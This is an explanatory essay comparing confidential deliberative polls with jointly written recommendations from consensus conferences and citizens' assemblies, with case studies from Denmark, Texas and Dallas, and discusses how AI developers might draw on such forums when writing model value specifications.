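# Confidential surveys or group recommendations: how deliberative forums should report public judgment, and what this means for AI value specifications

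## How deliberative forums work and where the designs part

A deliberative forum is a group of randomly selected people who receive balanced information about a public issue, question experts and discuss the issue with one another. Political scientists also call it a minipublic. Governments, parliaments and researchers convene these forums to find out what members of the public think once they have studied an issue.

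An ordinary opinion poll cannot supply this, because most people have little reason to study a policy question before a pollster calls. Learning about pension reform takes several evenings, and one citizen's better-informed opinion changes almost nothing. Social scientists call the result rational ignorance. According to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling®* (2009), an entry in an online encyclopedia of public participation, pollsters then often collect "phantom opinions", answers given with hardly any thought.

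A considered judgment is the opinion a person holds after receiving information and weighing arguments on several sides. All the designs aim to produce such judgments, but they differ in how participants report them. In some forums, each person fills in a confidential questionnaire and the organisers publish the percentages. In others, the group writes and adopts a text.

### The steps most designs share

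Organisers first choose participants by lottery, usually in two stages. They invite a large random sample, then select a smaller group from those who accept, matching the population in age, gender, ethnicity and social background, according to *Citizens' assemblies*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a British think tank.

Forums differ in how hard they try to recruit reluctant people. For a deliberative poll, interviewers ring each number several times and ask for whoever in the household has the next birthday, so that retirees and people who usually answer the phone are not overrepresented. Organisers also pay participants, typically $75 to $200 a day, which brings in people on low incomes. According to Participedia's *Participatory Consensus Conferences* (2010), the Danish Board of Technology, the public body that developed the consensus conference, invited 2,000 people at random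 and asked anyone interested to send a letter about themselves and their motives. It picked 120 to 150 applicants with varied backgrounds, then narrowed them to a panel of 14. Requiring a letter favours keen people, and a panel of 14 can be varied but is too small to be a statistically representative sample. Larger forums also struggle to meet that standard, and the political scientists Grönlund and Setälä judge in *Deliberative mini-publics* that almost all forums fall short of it.

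Participants then receive a written briefing that sets out the facts and the competing positions. An advisory group or a panel of experts checks it for balance beforehand, and organisers often publish it so that outsiders can look for bias. In a citizens' assembly, presentations by specialists, interest groups and campaigners take up much of the early programme.

Participants then talk in small groups, each with a trained moderator. Under the ground rules, participants should respect one another and give reasons for their views. The rules are loose in a deliberative poll, where participants may tell personal stories or argue from self-interest, and the moderator mainly makes sure that everyone gets to speak. Moderators do more in other forums, and Grönlund and Setälä expect them to be most active where the group has to produce a joint statement. Software can also moderate, as it did in September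 2021 when 962 Americans deliberated about climate and energy on a Stanford University platform.

The small groups also prepare questions for experts, who answer them in front of the whole forum. In a deliberative poll, politicians from rival parties often answer questions too. Members of a Danish panel could also influence which experts the organisers invited. Some organisers send the experts round the small groups instead of seating them on a stage, to reduce the risk that they dominate the discussion.

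Participants learn from this process, and many change their minds. Participedia reports that opinion shifted on about two-thirds of the questions asked in deliberative polls held by the late 2000s. Critics such as the political scientist Everett Ladd have questioned what such shifts mean. Ladd pointed to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave better because someone is studying them. Participants in front of television cameras may be responding to the attention as much as to the evidence. That worry applies to any forum that meets in public view, whether it ends in a confidential survey or a group recommendation.

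### Where the designs came from

The first forums of this kind date from the 1970s. Peter Dienel, a sociologist at the University of Wuppertal in Germany, devised the planning cell, in which groups of about 25 people work in parallel on the same problem and the organisers collate their findings in a report. Ned Crosby developed the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971, modelling it on the court jury. The first randomly selected jury met in Minnesota in 1974 and examined health-care plans.

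The Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish parliament had set up, adapted the consensus conference from an American format of the same name, giving ordinary citizens a central place in it. Its first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture.

In a 1988 *Atlantic Monthly* article, James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, proposed combining the lottery of ancient Athens with the sampling methods that George Gallup had brought to opinion research. The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 randomly selected Britons spent a weekend on crime policy and Channel 4 broadcast a two-hour programme about it. Almost half of the participants changed their initial position, most towards a more moderate one. Organisers have since run more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford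 University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*.

Citizens' assemblies were the last of these designs to appear, and Grönlund and Setälä trace them to Gordon Gibson in Canada in 2002. Ireland has used assemblies for constitutional questions, and France and the United Kingdom convened assemblies of 150 and 108 people to discuss climate policy in 2019 and 2020. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a report from the OECD group of mostly wealthy countries, covers close to 300 forums of all types commissioned by public authorities.

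These origins partly explain why the designs end differently. Crosby borrowed from the court jury, which returns a verdict. The Danish board advised a parliament, which needed conclusions it could read. Fishkin wanted to improve the opinion poll and kept its questionnaire.

### What participants produce at the end

The OECD sorts the designs by purpose and separates "informed citizen recommendations" from "citizen opinion". The table compares the three designs that matter most here. Its ranges come mainly from Grönlund and Setälä. Its averages for citizens' assemblies come from the Institute for Government's analysis of 89 assemblies in an OECD database.

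| | Deliberative poll | Consensus conference | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 to more than 1,000 people | 10 to 25 people; 14 in the Danish model | 50 to 160 people; 85 on average |
| Duration | 2 to 3 days, often one weekend | 7 to 8 days: two preparatory weekends and a conference of 3 or 4 days | A series of weekends; 9 meeting days spread over 17 weeks on average |
| Task | Learn about the issue and form an individual opinion | Question experts on a technical subject and reach a collective position | Work out recommendations on a policy question |
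| Final step | Each person answers the opening questionnaire again, in confidence | The panel writes a joint document and reads it aloud to experts, audience and press | Members vote on the recommendations |
| Published output | Percentages before and after deliberation | A document with the panel's conclusions and recommendations | A set of recommendations to a government or parliament |

Some of these entries hide variation. Grönlund and Setälä give 20 to 30 days as the typical length of a citizens' assembly, but the average is nine days, so probably only the most ambitious last that long. The panel in a consensus conference may accept its statement by majority as well as unanimously. Most forums of every type hand out questionnaires before and after the discussion, if only for research. A deliberative poll differs in that the questionnaire answers are its result, and its organisers seek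 no group decision because they worry about group pressure.

In a 2007 poll, 255 Bulgarians deliberated in Sofia about the country's Roma minority. The share who wanted Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 percent, and support for hiring more Roma police officers rose from 32 to 56 percent, according to Stanford University. But the share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease also rose, from 60 to 69 percent. The results report all three figures, and no participant had to reconcile them. If the same people had been writing a joint statement, they would have had to decide whether to include that last belief and how to word it.

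The recipient of a written recommendation can accept or reject it, but it is harder to say what accepting or rejecting a survey percentage would involve. Scotland's citizens' assembly of 2019–20 agreed on a ten-point vision for the country and 60 recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendations go to a dedicated parliamentary committee, and the government must give reasons for any it rejects.

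Still, a survey can guide a decision when its questionnaire lists the options to be decided on. In 2005, organisers in the Chinese township of Zeguo held a deliberative poll on the local budget with 275 randomly selected residents. Most members of the local People's Congress then voted to fund the twelve infrastructure projects that the residents had ranked highest. However, the residents were choosing among projects already under consideration. A poll's organisers write its questions and options, while the members of a consensus conference write their own conclusions and can include points that no organiser thought to ask about.

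### Value specifications for AI models

The same choice now arises for companies that build AI. A value specification is a written statement of how an AI model should behave and which values should guide it. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Anthropic calls its own the constitution of its model, Claude, and published a new version in January 2026. Developers around the world have begun to issue such documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them. Specifications also have a regulatory use in Europe. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions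 and which topics it should refuse.

The contents range from broad values to worked examples of specific cases. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first makes the user justify the venture on ethical grounds.

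To change a model's behaviour, a developer has to turn the published specification into training material. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) summarises one established method, Constitutional AI. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and revises it, and the developer trains the model on the revised answers. Later, the model judges its own outputs against the principles, and those judgments supply the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scores highly. Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to generate practice conversations, suitable responses and rankings of possible responses, which can then help train later versions. OpenAI also trains its models to follow its specification, and tests them against it with a set of short scenarios. Both companies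 concede that their models do not always behave as the documents prescribe. Training can lag behind the text, and it cannot cover every situation users create.

OpenAI says developers should consult the public because greater intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make between values. A capable model can work out a proof without detailed rules, but no calculation can determine how far it should go in helping with a request that some people find offensive. Somebody has to choose, and the choice becomes the default for a very large number of users. OpenAI holds that no single institution should make it for everyone.

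OpenAI took a first step in 2025, when it asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to rank alternative responses to sensitive prompts and explain their rankings (*Collective alignment*, 2025). It changed parts of the Model Spec afterwards. This was a survey with no deliberative forum, and participants judged each case separately, without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI concluded that better methods would need more context and "more time for deliberation".

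A developer who convenes a deliberative forum has to decide before it begins whether the public's contribution will be a distribution of individual judgments or a text that the group endorses. The decision has to come first because a weekend that leads up to a questionnaire needs a different programme from a series of drafting sessions.

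## The case for confidential individual surveys

A deliberative poll centres on its questionnaire from the first interview. Organisers design most of the process to find out what people think before they study an issue, what they think afterwards, and whether the event caused the difference.

### From the first interview to the final answers

Interviewers give the questionnaire to a random sample of the population before inviting anyone to the event. People who decline have already given their opinions, so the organisers can check how far those who come differ from those who stay at home. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) report in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* that participants in their polls were slightly older, better educated and more interested in the topic than those who stayed away.

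The advisory committee that checks the briefing needs members from rival sides, because much of the briefing is made up of debatable claims about what a policy would cost or achieve. The briefing for a series of polls on electricity in Texas, for example, compared coal, gas, renewable energy and conservation, and discussed subsidies for poor customers.

Participants then have several weeks at home. Many read and talk about the subject, mostly using sources they already agree with and talking to people like themselves. A Danish poll held before the 2000 referendum on the euro showed the effect, because its organisers added an extra round of questions on arrival. Supporters of the euro had learned facts at home that favoured a yes vote, and opponents had learned facts that favoured a no. During the weekend, each side learned more of the facts it had avoided.

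At the event, organisers assign participants to small groups at random, which keeps like-minded people from sitting together. The moderator works through the arguments for and against each proposal and never calls for a show of hands. A participant can therefore speak for one side, or try out an argument, without telling anyone how they will answer the final survey. The group has to agree only on which questions to put to the experts in the plenary session. Fishkin and Luskin say this is the only consensus a deliberative poll seeks, and that groups tend to choose a question because their members disagree about the answer.

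On the last day, everyone confidentially fills in the original questionnaire again. Many polls also survey a control group, a separate random sample that answers the same questions over the same period but does not deliberate. In a June 2025 poll in Philadelphia, 175 Pennsylvania voters deliberated and 502 others served as the control group, according to the organisers' summary, *America in One Room* (2025).

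To see how the results look, suppose 300 residents of a city deliberate about charging drivers to enter the centre, while 600 others form the control group.

| Answer | Participants, before | Participants, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the charge | 30% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Neutral or don't know | 22% | 10% | 22% | 21% |
| Oppose the charge | 48% | 38% | 47% | 46% |

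Support rose by 22 points among participants and by 2 points in the control group. Something outside the event, perhaps a news story, may have moved everyone by 2 points, so the organisers would credit deliberation with the other 20. The 22 points are also a net figure, because some people may have gone from support to opposition while more went the other way. The organisers can count both groups because they match each person's two questionnaires. The answers are confidential in that other participants never see them.

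Comparison with a control group measures the effect of the whole process, including the weeks at home before the weekend. To measure the weekend's effect separately, Fishkin and Luskin planned a questionnaire on arrival for a European poll in 2007, as the Danish organisers had done. In other polls, people who received only the briefing changed their opinions little or not at all, which suggests that discussion causes much of the change.

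### Why count each answer separately

Fishkin and Luskin start from a conflict between the democratic values of political equality and deliberation. Primaries, referendums and the direct election of senators gave American voters more equal power, but also moved decisions from legislators, who at least sometimes debate them, to a public that mostly does not. A deliberative poll is meant to achieve both values on a small scale.

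Political equality, in their definition, means counting everyone's preferences equally, so that each person has the same chance of casting the deciding vote. A lottery preserves that equality when only a few hundred people take part, because everyone had the same chance of being selected. The questionnaire preserves it among the participants. A fluent speaker may persuade others, but still fills in only one form, which counts the same as everyone else's.

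Deliberation, the other value, means weighing competing considerations in a discussion that meets five conditions. Participants should support their arguments with reasonably accurate facts, answer arguments with counterarguments, listen civilly, and judge arguments on their merits regardless of who makes them. The discussion should also cover every view held by a significant part of the population. These conditions concern procedure and don't require participants to reach agreement or argue from principles that everyone could accept, as some theories of deliberation do.

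Counting everyone's answers equally would achieve little if people answered as their neighbours expected. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned, because members hear more arguments for the majority's side and adjust their views to fit in with one another. The designers of the deliberative poll intend balanced briefings, moderators and expert panels to even out the arguments, and confidential answers to remove the reward for fitting in.

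Fishkin, in *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical* (2011), adds that a group told to agree may produce a false consensus, in which members go along with a view they do not hold. Jurors, for example, know one another's positions and are under pressure to reach a result. Fishkin argues that a confidential survey avoids this problem and loses nothing, since any real agreement among the participants will appear in their answers.

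This argument works only for agreement on the options in the questionnaire. Two camps might both accept a compromise that nobody had thought of when the questionnaire was written, and their separate answers would still show a split.

Confidentiality also protects only the final answer. Group members listen to one another for a weekend, and a person can sincerely adopt a view because the rest of the group holds it. In 2005, Fishkin and Luskin wrote only that the secret ballot "may limit" the pressure to conform, and they listed the effect of collecting opinions less confidentially among the questions they had yet to study. Luskin, Sood and colleagues later examined claims that discussion distorts opinion in small groups in *Deliberative Distortions?*

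The last part of Fishkin and Luskin's argument is that the poll should find out what the public would think about an issue if it knew more and had talked it over with a wide variety of people. They compare this with the philosopher John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Rawls had to imagine what people would choose, whereas Fishkin and Luskin propose to create the conditions for informed discussion and observe the outcome. They believe this outcome has some force as a recommendation to policymakers and other citizens.

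If that is the aim, disagreement is a valid finding. In 2009, residents of Poznań in Poland deliberated about who should run the city's football stadium. Stanford University reports that support for a private operator rose from 28 to 48 percent, making it the most popular choice but still short of a majority. That is a complete result for a poll, but a group instructed to recommend an operator would have had to keep talking or settle for a divided vote.

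The case also depends on the final answers being better considered than the first ones. In support, Fishkin and Luskin report that the participants who knew most at the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the overall change in opinion, while age, education and other social characteristics barely predicted who changed or in which direction. Both findings fit the idea that information changed people's opinions, but they do not prove it, since people who learn a lot in a weekend may also be more open to changing their minds for other reasons.

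Fishkin has since put more weight on manipulation. In *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* (2025), he argues that propaganda and misinformation have broken the connection between the will of the people and political action. Random selection is part of the remedy because campaigners can easily flood an open consultation but cannot add themselves to a random sample. During two wars and an economic crisis, Barack Obama's transition team invited ideas from anyone online, and the contributors gave top priority to legalising marijuana and online gambling.

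### A national poll in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States attended America in One Room, a long-weekend poll in Dallas, and all but three stayed to the end. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them along with a control group of 844. The participants met in groups of about 13 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 proposals on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

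The table shows some of the largest changes. The figures for the whole sample come from the organisers' executive summary, *America in One Room*, and most of the party figures from Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

| Proposal | Support in the whole sample | Support in the party that moved most |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying for legal residence | 45% → 25% | Republicans: 79% → 40% |
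| Continue protection for people brought to the US illegally as children | 65% → 79% | Republicans: 36% → 61% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 47% → 74% | Republicans: 23% → 62% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 35% → 25% | Republicans: 69% → 48% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 54% → 39% | Democrats: 82% → 59% |
| Give every newborn a government bond to use at 18 | 43% → 13% | Democrats: 62% → 21% |

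The control group's views on these issues hardly changed. Participants' average score on seven factual questions also rose from 46 to 60 percent, while the control group's rose by one point.

Fishkin and colleagues focused on 26 proposals on which the parties began far apart, with at least 15 percent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The average positions of Republicans and Democrats moved closer on 22 of them. Partisans also rated each other more warmly. On a "feeling thermometer" running from cold to warm, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, with no real change in the control group.

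Participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. Some movement inwards would be expected anyway, because someone at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inwards. But control group members who started at the extremes faced the same limit, and the participants' shift was significantly larger than theirs on every proposal.

The parties did not converge on every proposal. The gap widened slightly on expanding oil and gas production and on the Green New Deal, a large programme of spending on infrastructure and renewable energy. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had been less divisive. Some of the changes faded afterwards, although more than a year later participants still differed from the control group in voting intention.

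Results published in this form show how large the minority was. A quarter of the sample, and 40 percent of Republicans, still wanted undocumented immigrants to leave before applying. A joint statement in favour of a more welcoming policy could have had majority support without showing how many participants disagreed.

### Who writes the questions

A confidential survey counts participants equally, but only on the options listed on a form they did not write. The political theorist Robert Dahl named control of the agenda as one of five standards for a democratic procedure, along with inclusion, effective participation, enlightened understanding and equal votes. *Deliberative Mini-Publics*, a collection of research on these forums, applies the same five standards to deliberative polls. The objection is still being raised. The political scientist Jane Suiter subtitled her contribution to *Review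 Symposium of James Fishkin's Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* (2026), by Mansbridge, Gastil and colleagues, "But Who Sets the Question?"

In 2023 the journalist James Traub watched an online poll on electoral reform. He reports in *Can We Deliberate, Please?* that Fishkin's team asked a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the proposals. Stanford scholars wrote the background material, and a survey expert turned some 40 proposals into a questionnaire. Traub remarks that political scientists are "hardly the final authority on how to save democracy". Participants in the group he followed struggled to understand some of the less familiar ideas. One of the reforms was deliberative polling itself, so the organisers were asking people to judge the organisers' own method. An AI company that polled the public on the rules for its own model would be in a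 similar position.

A fixed question can miss part of what participants think, as in the Dallas vote on the minimum wage. Participants worried that a single national figure of $15 ignored regional differences, but their doubts appeared in the results as a fall in support for $15. A group drafting its own recommendation could have proposed a minimum wage that varied by region.

Fishkin's usual reply is that the organisers do not control the agenda alone, because an advisory committee with members from different sides of the issue puts it together (Fishkin 2018). This makes it hard to slip in a loaded question or leave out a major camp's favourite policy, but it does less to get ideas that no organised group supports onto the agenda. Fishkin made a similar point in 2011 in response to the planning scholar Lawrence Susskind, who preferred negotiation among stakeholders. Fishkin objected that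 stakeholders mostly appoint themselves and that many people would be surprised to learn who claims to speak for them. If so, a committee of stakeholders is a doubtful guide to which questions the public would want to answer.

Fixing the wording early is also practical, because researchers need identical questions before and after deliberation to measure change and to compare participants with a control group. Only the core questions need to be fixed for this, so participants could propose extra questions during the weekend and answer them in the final questionnaire. Those answers could not be compared with earlier ones, but they would still be confidential and count equally.

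The organisers of America in One Room gave the public some influence over the agenda. They took most of the five issue areas from an earlier NORC survey, which had asked what the public hoped to hear about in the presidential campaign, but the 47 proposals came from candidates and other policymakers. In Dallas, the participants chose the questions for the experts, could add arguments to those in the briefing, and could send queries to neutral fact-checkers. These measures answer the charge of manipulation better than they meet Dahl's demand for public control of the agenda.

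### Percentages without reasons or promises

The other common complaint is that a table of percentages contains no reasons. Support for the Trans-Pacific Partnership rose by 27 points in Dallas, but a trade minister who read only the table would not learn why. Even the organisers sometimes had to guess. Their executive summary says Democrats retreated on the minimum wage "perhaps" because they realised that different places would be affected differently. The 2021 article is firmer and refers to concerns raised during the event.

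Researchers can recover some of the participants' reasons. Questionnaires often ask about values and factual beliefs as well as policies, and Fishkin and Luskin found that people's values and beliefs predicted their policy preferences better after deliberation than before, which suggests that participants had connected their conclusions to their premises. Researchers can also study what people said in the groups. In *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa*, Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues (2017) used both kinds of evidence from two polls in rural Uganda and concluded that identifiable reasons supported the changes of opinion. But the researchers put these reasons together, and no participant has read the explanation and agreed that it is theirs.

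A poll also doesn't commit its participants, who have signed nothing, and often no authority has agreed to act on the result. Traub found that the Texas electricity polls were still the only case in which a political body in the United States had authorised one of Fishkin's polls and accepted its outcome.

In Texas, the polls had an unusually direct link to a decision. State regulators required eight utilities to consult the public about future power supplies, and the commissioners who would rule on the utilities' plans answered questions at the final session of each weekend. Across the eight polls, between 52 and 84 percent of participants said they would pay more on their monthly bill for renewable energy. The plans that followed included substantial investment in it, and by 2007 Texas had overtaken California as the leading state for wind power. Fishkin quotes the head of a renewable energy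 trade association, an interested party, who credits the polls. But Traub also cites a later study in which utilities changed their commitment to renewables because of what they had heard from customers.

Other governments have made firmer commitments to deliberative polls. Mongolia passed a law in 2017 that requires one before the government considers a constitutional amendment. In the same year President Moon Jae-in of South Korea, who had campaigned against nuclear power, promised to abide by a poll on whether to continue building two reactors, and the participants voted to build them. In both countries politicians made the commitment before anyone deliberated. Written recommendations do not commit a government in the same way. The members of France's climate assembly sent President Macron 149 proposals, and he ignored the most far-reaching of them. The members later rated the government's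 response 3 out of 10.

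## The case for a jointly written recommendation

Unlike people who each fill in a questionnaire, people who write a text together have to find wording for every sentence that the rest of the group can accept, and anyone who wants a proposal included has to explain why. Defenders of joint recommendations believe that this process produces better proposals, and that a government can do more with a reasoned text than with a table of percentages. The Danish consensus conference is an especially demanding version, because a panel of ordinary citizens sets the questions, helps choose the experts and writes the document itself.

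### How a Danish panel writes its document

In a manual for organisers from UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University, preparations start 24 weeks before the conference. The organisers set up a planning group of five or six experts and stakeholders, who comment on the briefing and approve the choice of panel members. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007), a case study of one conference, reports that the Danish Board of Technology also tried to keep "hidden experts" off its panels.

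The panel first meets about eleven weeks before the conference. Over a weekend, its members get to know one another, list all their questions and sort them into six to eight themes. Some organisers have opened this weekend with a discussion of members' deepest values, hoping it would help people understand one another's positions. Some panellists resisted because they did not yet know the others well enough.

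The organisers plan the first weekend, and the panel plans the second, a month later. Members now reduce their questions to one or two per theme and decide what kinds of expert should answer them. The organisers have a list of candidates ready, but they often have to find more at short notice because the list seldom satisfies the panel completely. Each expert receives only the questions in their own field and sends a written answer two weeks before the conference.

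The three-day conference is open to the public. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts give their answers and the panel cross-examines them, which can take six to eight hours. On the second morning, the panel asks about whatever is still unclear, and the audience may join in. The experts and the audience then leave, and the panel starts writing in private with a facilitator and a scribe.

The key questions structure the document. By late evening the panel has a first draft to discuss, and smaller groups then revise the answers. The panel "strives to find unanimous formulations", according to the Board's description of the method, reprinted in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*. The work often continues into the early morning, although some organisers set a time limit or add a fourth day.

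On the last day, the panel reads its document aloud. The experts can clear up misunderstandings and correct factual errors, but they have no say over the panel's opinions. The Board then sends the document to members of parliament with the experts' papers.

Organisers differ on how much agreement they want. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025) describes consensus as a shared understanding that members reach through deliberation, without bargaining or a majority vote. Health Canada tells organisers that the panel's verdict does not have to be unanimous.

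A panel that seeks unanimity can still take a firm position. The Context Institute reports that one Danish panel called genetically engineering new pets "entirely unacceptable" but considered it ethical to use the same methods to develop a cancer treatment.

### From learning to drafting in a citizens' assembly

A hundred people cannot argue over a draft in one room the way fourteen can, so a citizens' assembly does much of its work at small tables. Involve's *Standards for citizens' assemblies*, a draft code from a British organisation that runs such assemblies, divides the programme into learning, deliberation and decision-making, with at least 30 hours for the whole process.

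Involve wants organisers to tell witnesses in the learning phase to support the discussion, not lead it. Members then weigh the arguments in groups of no more than nine. They change groups to talk to as many other members as possible, and in plenary sessions they hear what members at other tables think. In the last phase, members turn their conclusions into recommendations. Involve expects them to consider all the main trade-offs and make sure the recommendations are consistent with one another. The final report should also explain the reasons for the recommendations.

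Suppose that the city considering a charge on drivers convened an assembly instead of a poll. Participants at one table want to exempt low-paid night workers, and those at another want to spend the income on buses. In the plenary, someone points out that every exemption leaves less money for buses. The assembly must then decide how many drivers to exempt and whether the remaining income would pay for a useful bus service. It might recommend a charge with a discount for night workers, starting only once the new buses are running. Respondents could not have made that proposal on a questionnaire that offered only "support", "neutral" and "oppose".

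However, members do not always write the final text. Involve lists their helping to write the report as desirable but not essential, so an assembly can meet the minimum standard with a report its staff wrote.

In German planning cells, organisers write the combined report and participants nominated by each group approve the drafts. In one case, 425 Bavarians discussed consumer protection in 18 separate groups in 2001 and 2002. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) finds that planning cell reports tend to be more quantitative and contain fewer qualifications than reports that citizens write themselves. Much of what a joint text can add to a survey is conditions and qualifications, so the case for one is strongest when members control the wording.

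### What Habermas and Cohen ask for

The theoretical case comes from philosophers who hold that political decisions need justification as well as votes. One of them, Jürgen Habermas, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Such a discussion excludes nobody who has something relevant to contribute, gives everyone the same chance to speak, and is free of deception and coercion. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, summarise the hope behind this ideal, which is that if people argue in this way, the better argument can provide robust solutions to common problems.

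No forum can meet this test. Fourteen Danes who agree on a text have shown only that fourteen people could accept it, while Habermas's test requires that everyone affected could. Habermas does not require real legislatures to be unanimous, however. They may decide by majority, provided that the discussion can continue and the minority can try to reverse the decision later.

The philosopher Joshua Cohen's 1989 essay *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* describes an ideal procedure. Participants are free to consider any proposal, and they are equals, so wealth and power do not affect anyone's chance to contribute. They must give reasons for what they propose, and only those reasons may decide whether a proposal succeeds. They aim for unanimous agreement based on reasons that all of them find persuasive. Cohen accepts that they may not find such reasons even under ideal conditions, and then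 they vote. He expects the result to differ from a simple count of preferences, because the voters have been looking for reasons that the others could accept.

Both philosophers therefore ask for mutual justification, and neither treats a small group's unanimity as enough to make a decision legitimate. Much of what Cohen wants can also happen in a deliberative poll, where participants give reasons and answer objections all weekend. But they do not have to justify their final answers to each other. A participant can argue that a charge on drivers would hurt the poor, then tick "oppose" only because they do not want to pay it. When a group writes a joint text, someone who wants an exemption has to give the others a reason to include it.

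The reason may be insincere, since a car owner can talk about the poor in a drafting session too. The political theorist Jon Elster has argued that even this hypocrisy can do some good, because a person who claims to care about the common good has to propose something that plausibly serves it. The car owner might have to settle for an exemption for low-income drivers, which would be no use to a wealthy driver.

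### A conditional yes to environmental economics

Blok's case study shows that a panel with control of the text can attach conditions to its approval. In May 2003, a Danish panel considered whether politicians should rely on environmental economics, which puts a monetary value on environmental damage and benefits so that officials can compare them with other costs. The panel called it a useful practical tool, provided that certain conditions were met.

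Several of the conditions concerned how economists work. The panel wanted them to state the uncertainties publicly in every analysis and to involve experts from fields such as sociology, psychology and medicine in designing and checking the research. It also wanted politicians to set the goals of environmental policy and not leave ethical questions to economists.

The panel also objected that economists disagreed about the discount rate, the annual percentage by which they reduce the value of future costs and benefits. Damage of 100 million kroner 50 years from now counts as about 61 million today at a rate of 1 percent, but only about 9 million at 5 percent. Panel members feared that someone could manipulate a result by picking a convenient rate, and they wanted economists to agree on one.

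A survey question on whether to use environmental economics might have counted the same people as supporters without recording their conditions. The panel accepted the method because it expected safeguards, so a government that adopted the method without them could not honestly claim the panel's support.

A minister could answer this text point by point, for example by accepting the rule on uncertainty and explaining why outside experts are unnecessary. Involve asks decision-makers to promise, before an assembly starts, to respond to its recommendations in detail. *Consensus Conferences*, by newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that promotes citizens' panels, goes further and argues that a consensus report makes it harder to defend policies outside the agreement. A report can only have this effect if legislators read it and think it matters.

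### Did the Danish parliament listen?

Some early conferences seem to have influenced Danish policy. After the first, on gene technology in 1987, the Danish parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it opposed irradiating any food except dry spices. Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, describes a panel that objected to compulsory blood tests for job applicants, and partly credits the conference with a 1992 ban. The Board claims credit for a ban on genetic testing for jobs and insurance, which is probably the same measure.

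But a decision that follows a conference may have other causes. Hendriks points out that when parties or expert committees recommend the same policy as the citizens, it is hard to know whose advice mattered more.

For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998), researchers surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and polled the public on whether it had heard of the conferences. Joss concluded that public participation can help elected institutions assess technology but cannot do it for them, and that it is more likely to be effective in a country with a strong and articulate civil society.

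Heierbacher cites a European study of the same parliament. Three-quarters of its members were familiar with consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. That is an impressive reach for a panel of 14 people. Yet only 13 percent of those who knew the model, or about one in ten of all members, thought it sometimes led to parliamentary debates or to initiatives such as new laws.

Bad timing was part of the problem. Reports from the Board sometimes arrived years before parliament took up an issue, or a few months after it had decided. Parliament also had no duty to consider the citizens' recommendations, although foreign admirers often assumed it did. Horst and Irwin found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into Danish policy. The parliamentary group on environmental policy never discussed the 2003 panel's document, and Blok suggests this was because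 the government had already committed to environmental economics. The Board's project coordinator called the lack of interest unusual.

The Board's own position was also insecure. In 2002 a new right-wing government almost closed it during a campaign against what the prime minister called a "tyranny of experts", even though the Board was known for giving ordinary citizens a voice. According to Participedia, the government dissolved the Board in 2011, and a successor organisation has continued to use its method.

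Hendriks found little evidence that the conferences directly influenced policy in other countries. Many were run by universities, museums and campaign groups, which lacked the Danish Board's contacts in parliament. Some conferences started a public debate or added support to reforms already under way. Politicians and experts who followed them often changed their opinion of ordinary citizens, but rarely their opinion on the issue.

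This record is little evidence that a reasoned text influences legislators on its own. The Texas electricity polls produced percentages and still affected investment, because regulators had required the consultation and took part in it. A forum's link to a decision-maker seems to matter more than the form of its results.

### Who shapes the agreement?

A joint text is only worth having if the people who signed it reached the agreement themselves. The organisers of a consensus conference choose the subject, commission the briefing and propose most of the experts, so they have many chances to steer the panel. In 2003 the briefing opened with the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential. The Board wanted to avoid a polarised argument about it, and asked the panel to consider its strengths and weaknesses. Blok thinks this framing helps explain why the panel answered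 "yes, but". Members were free to reject the method outright, but the briefing made rejection look unrealistic. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France*, which compared two conferences held in 1998, also found that their democratic content depended heavily on how the organisers had first framed the issue.

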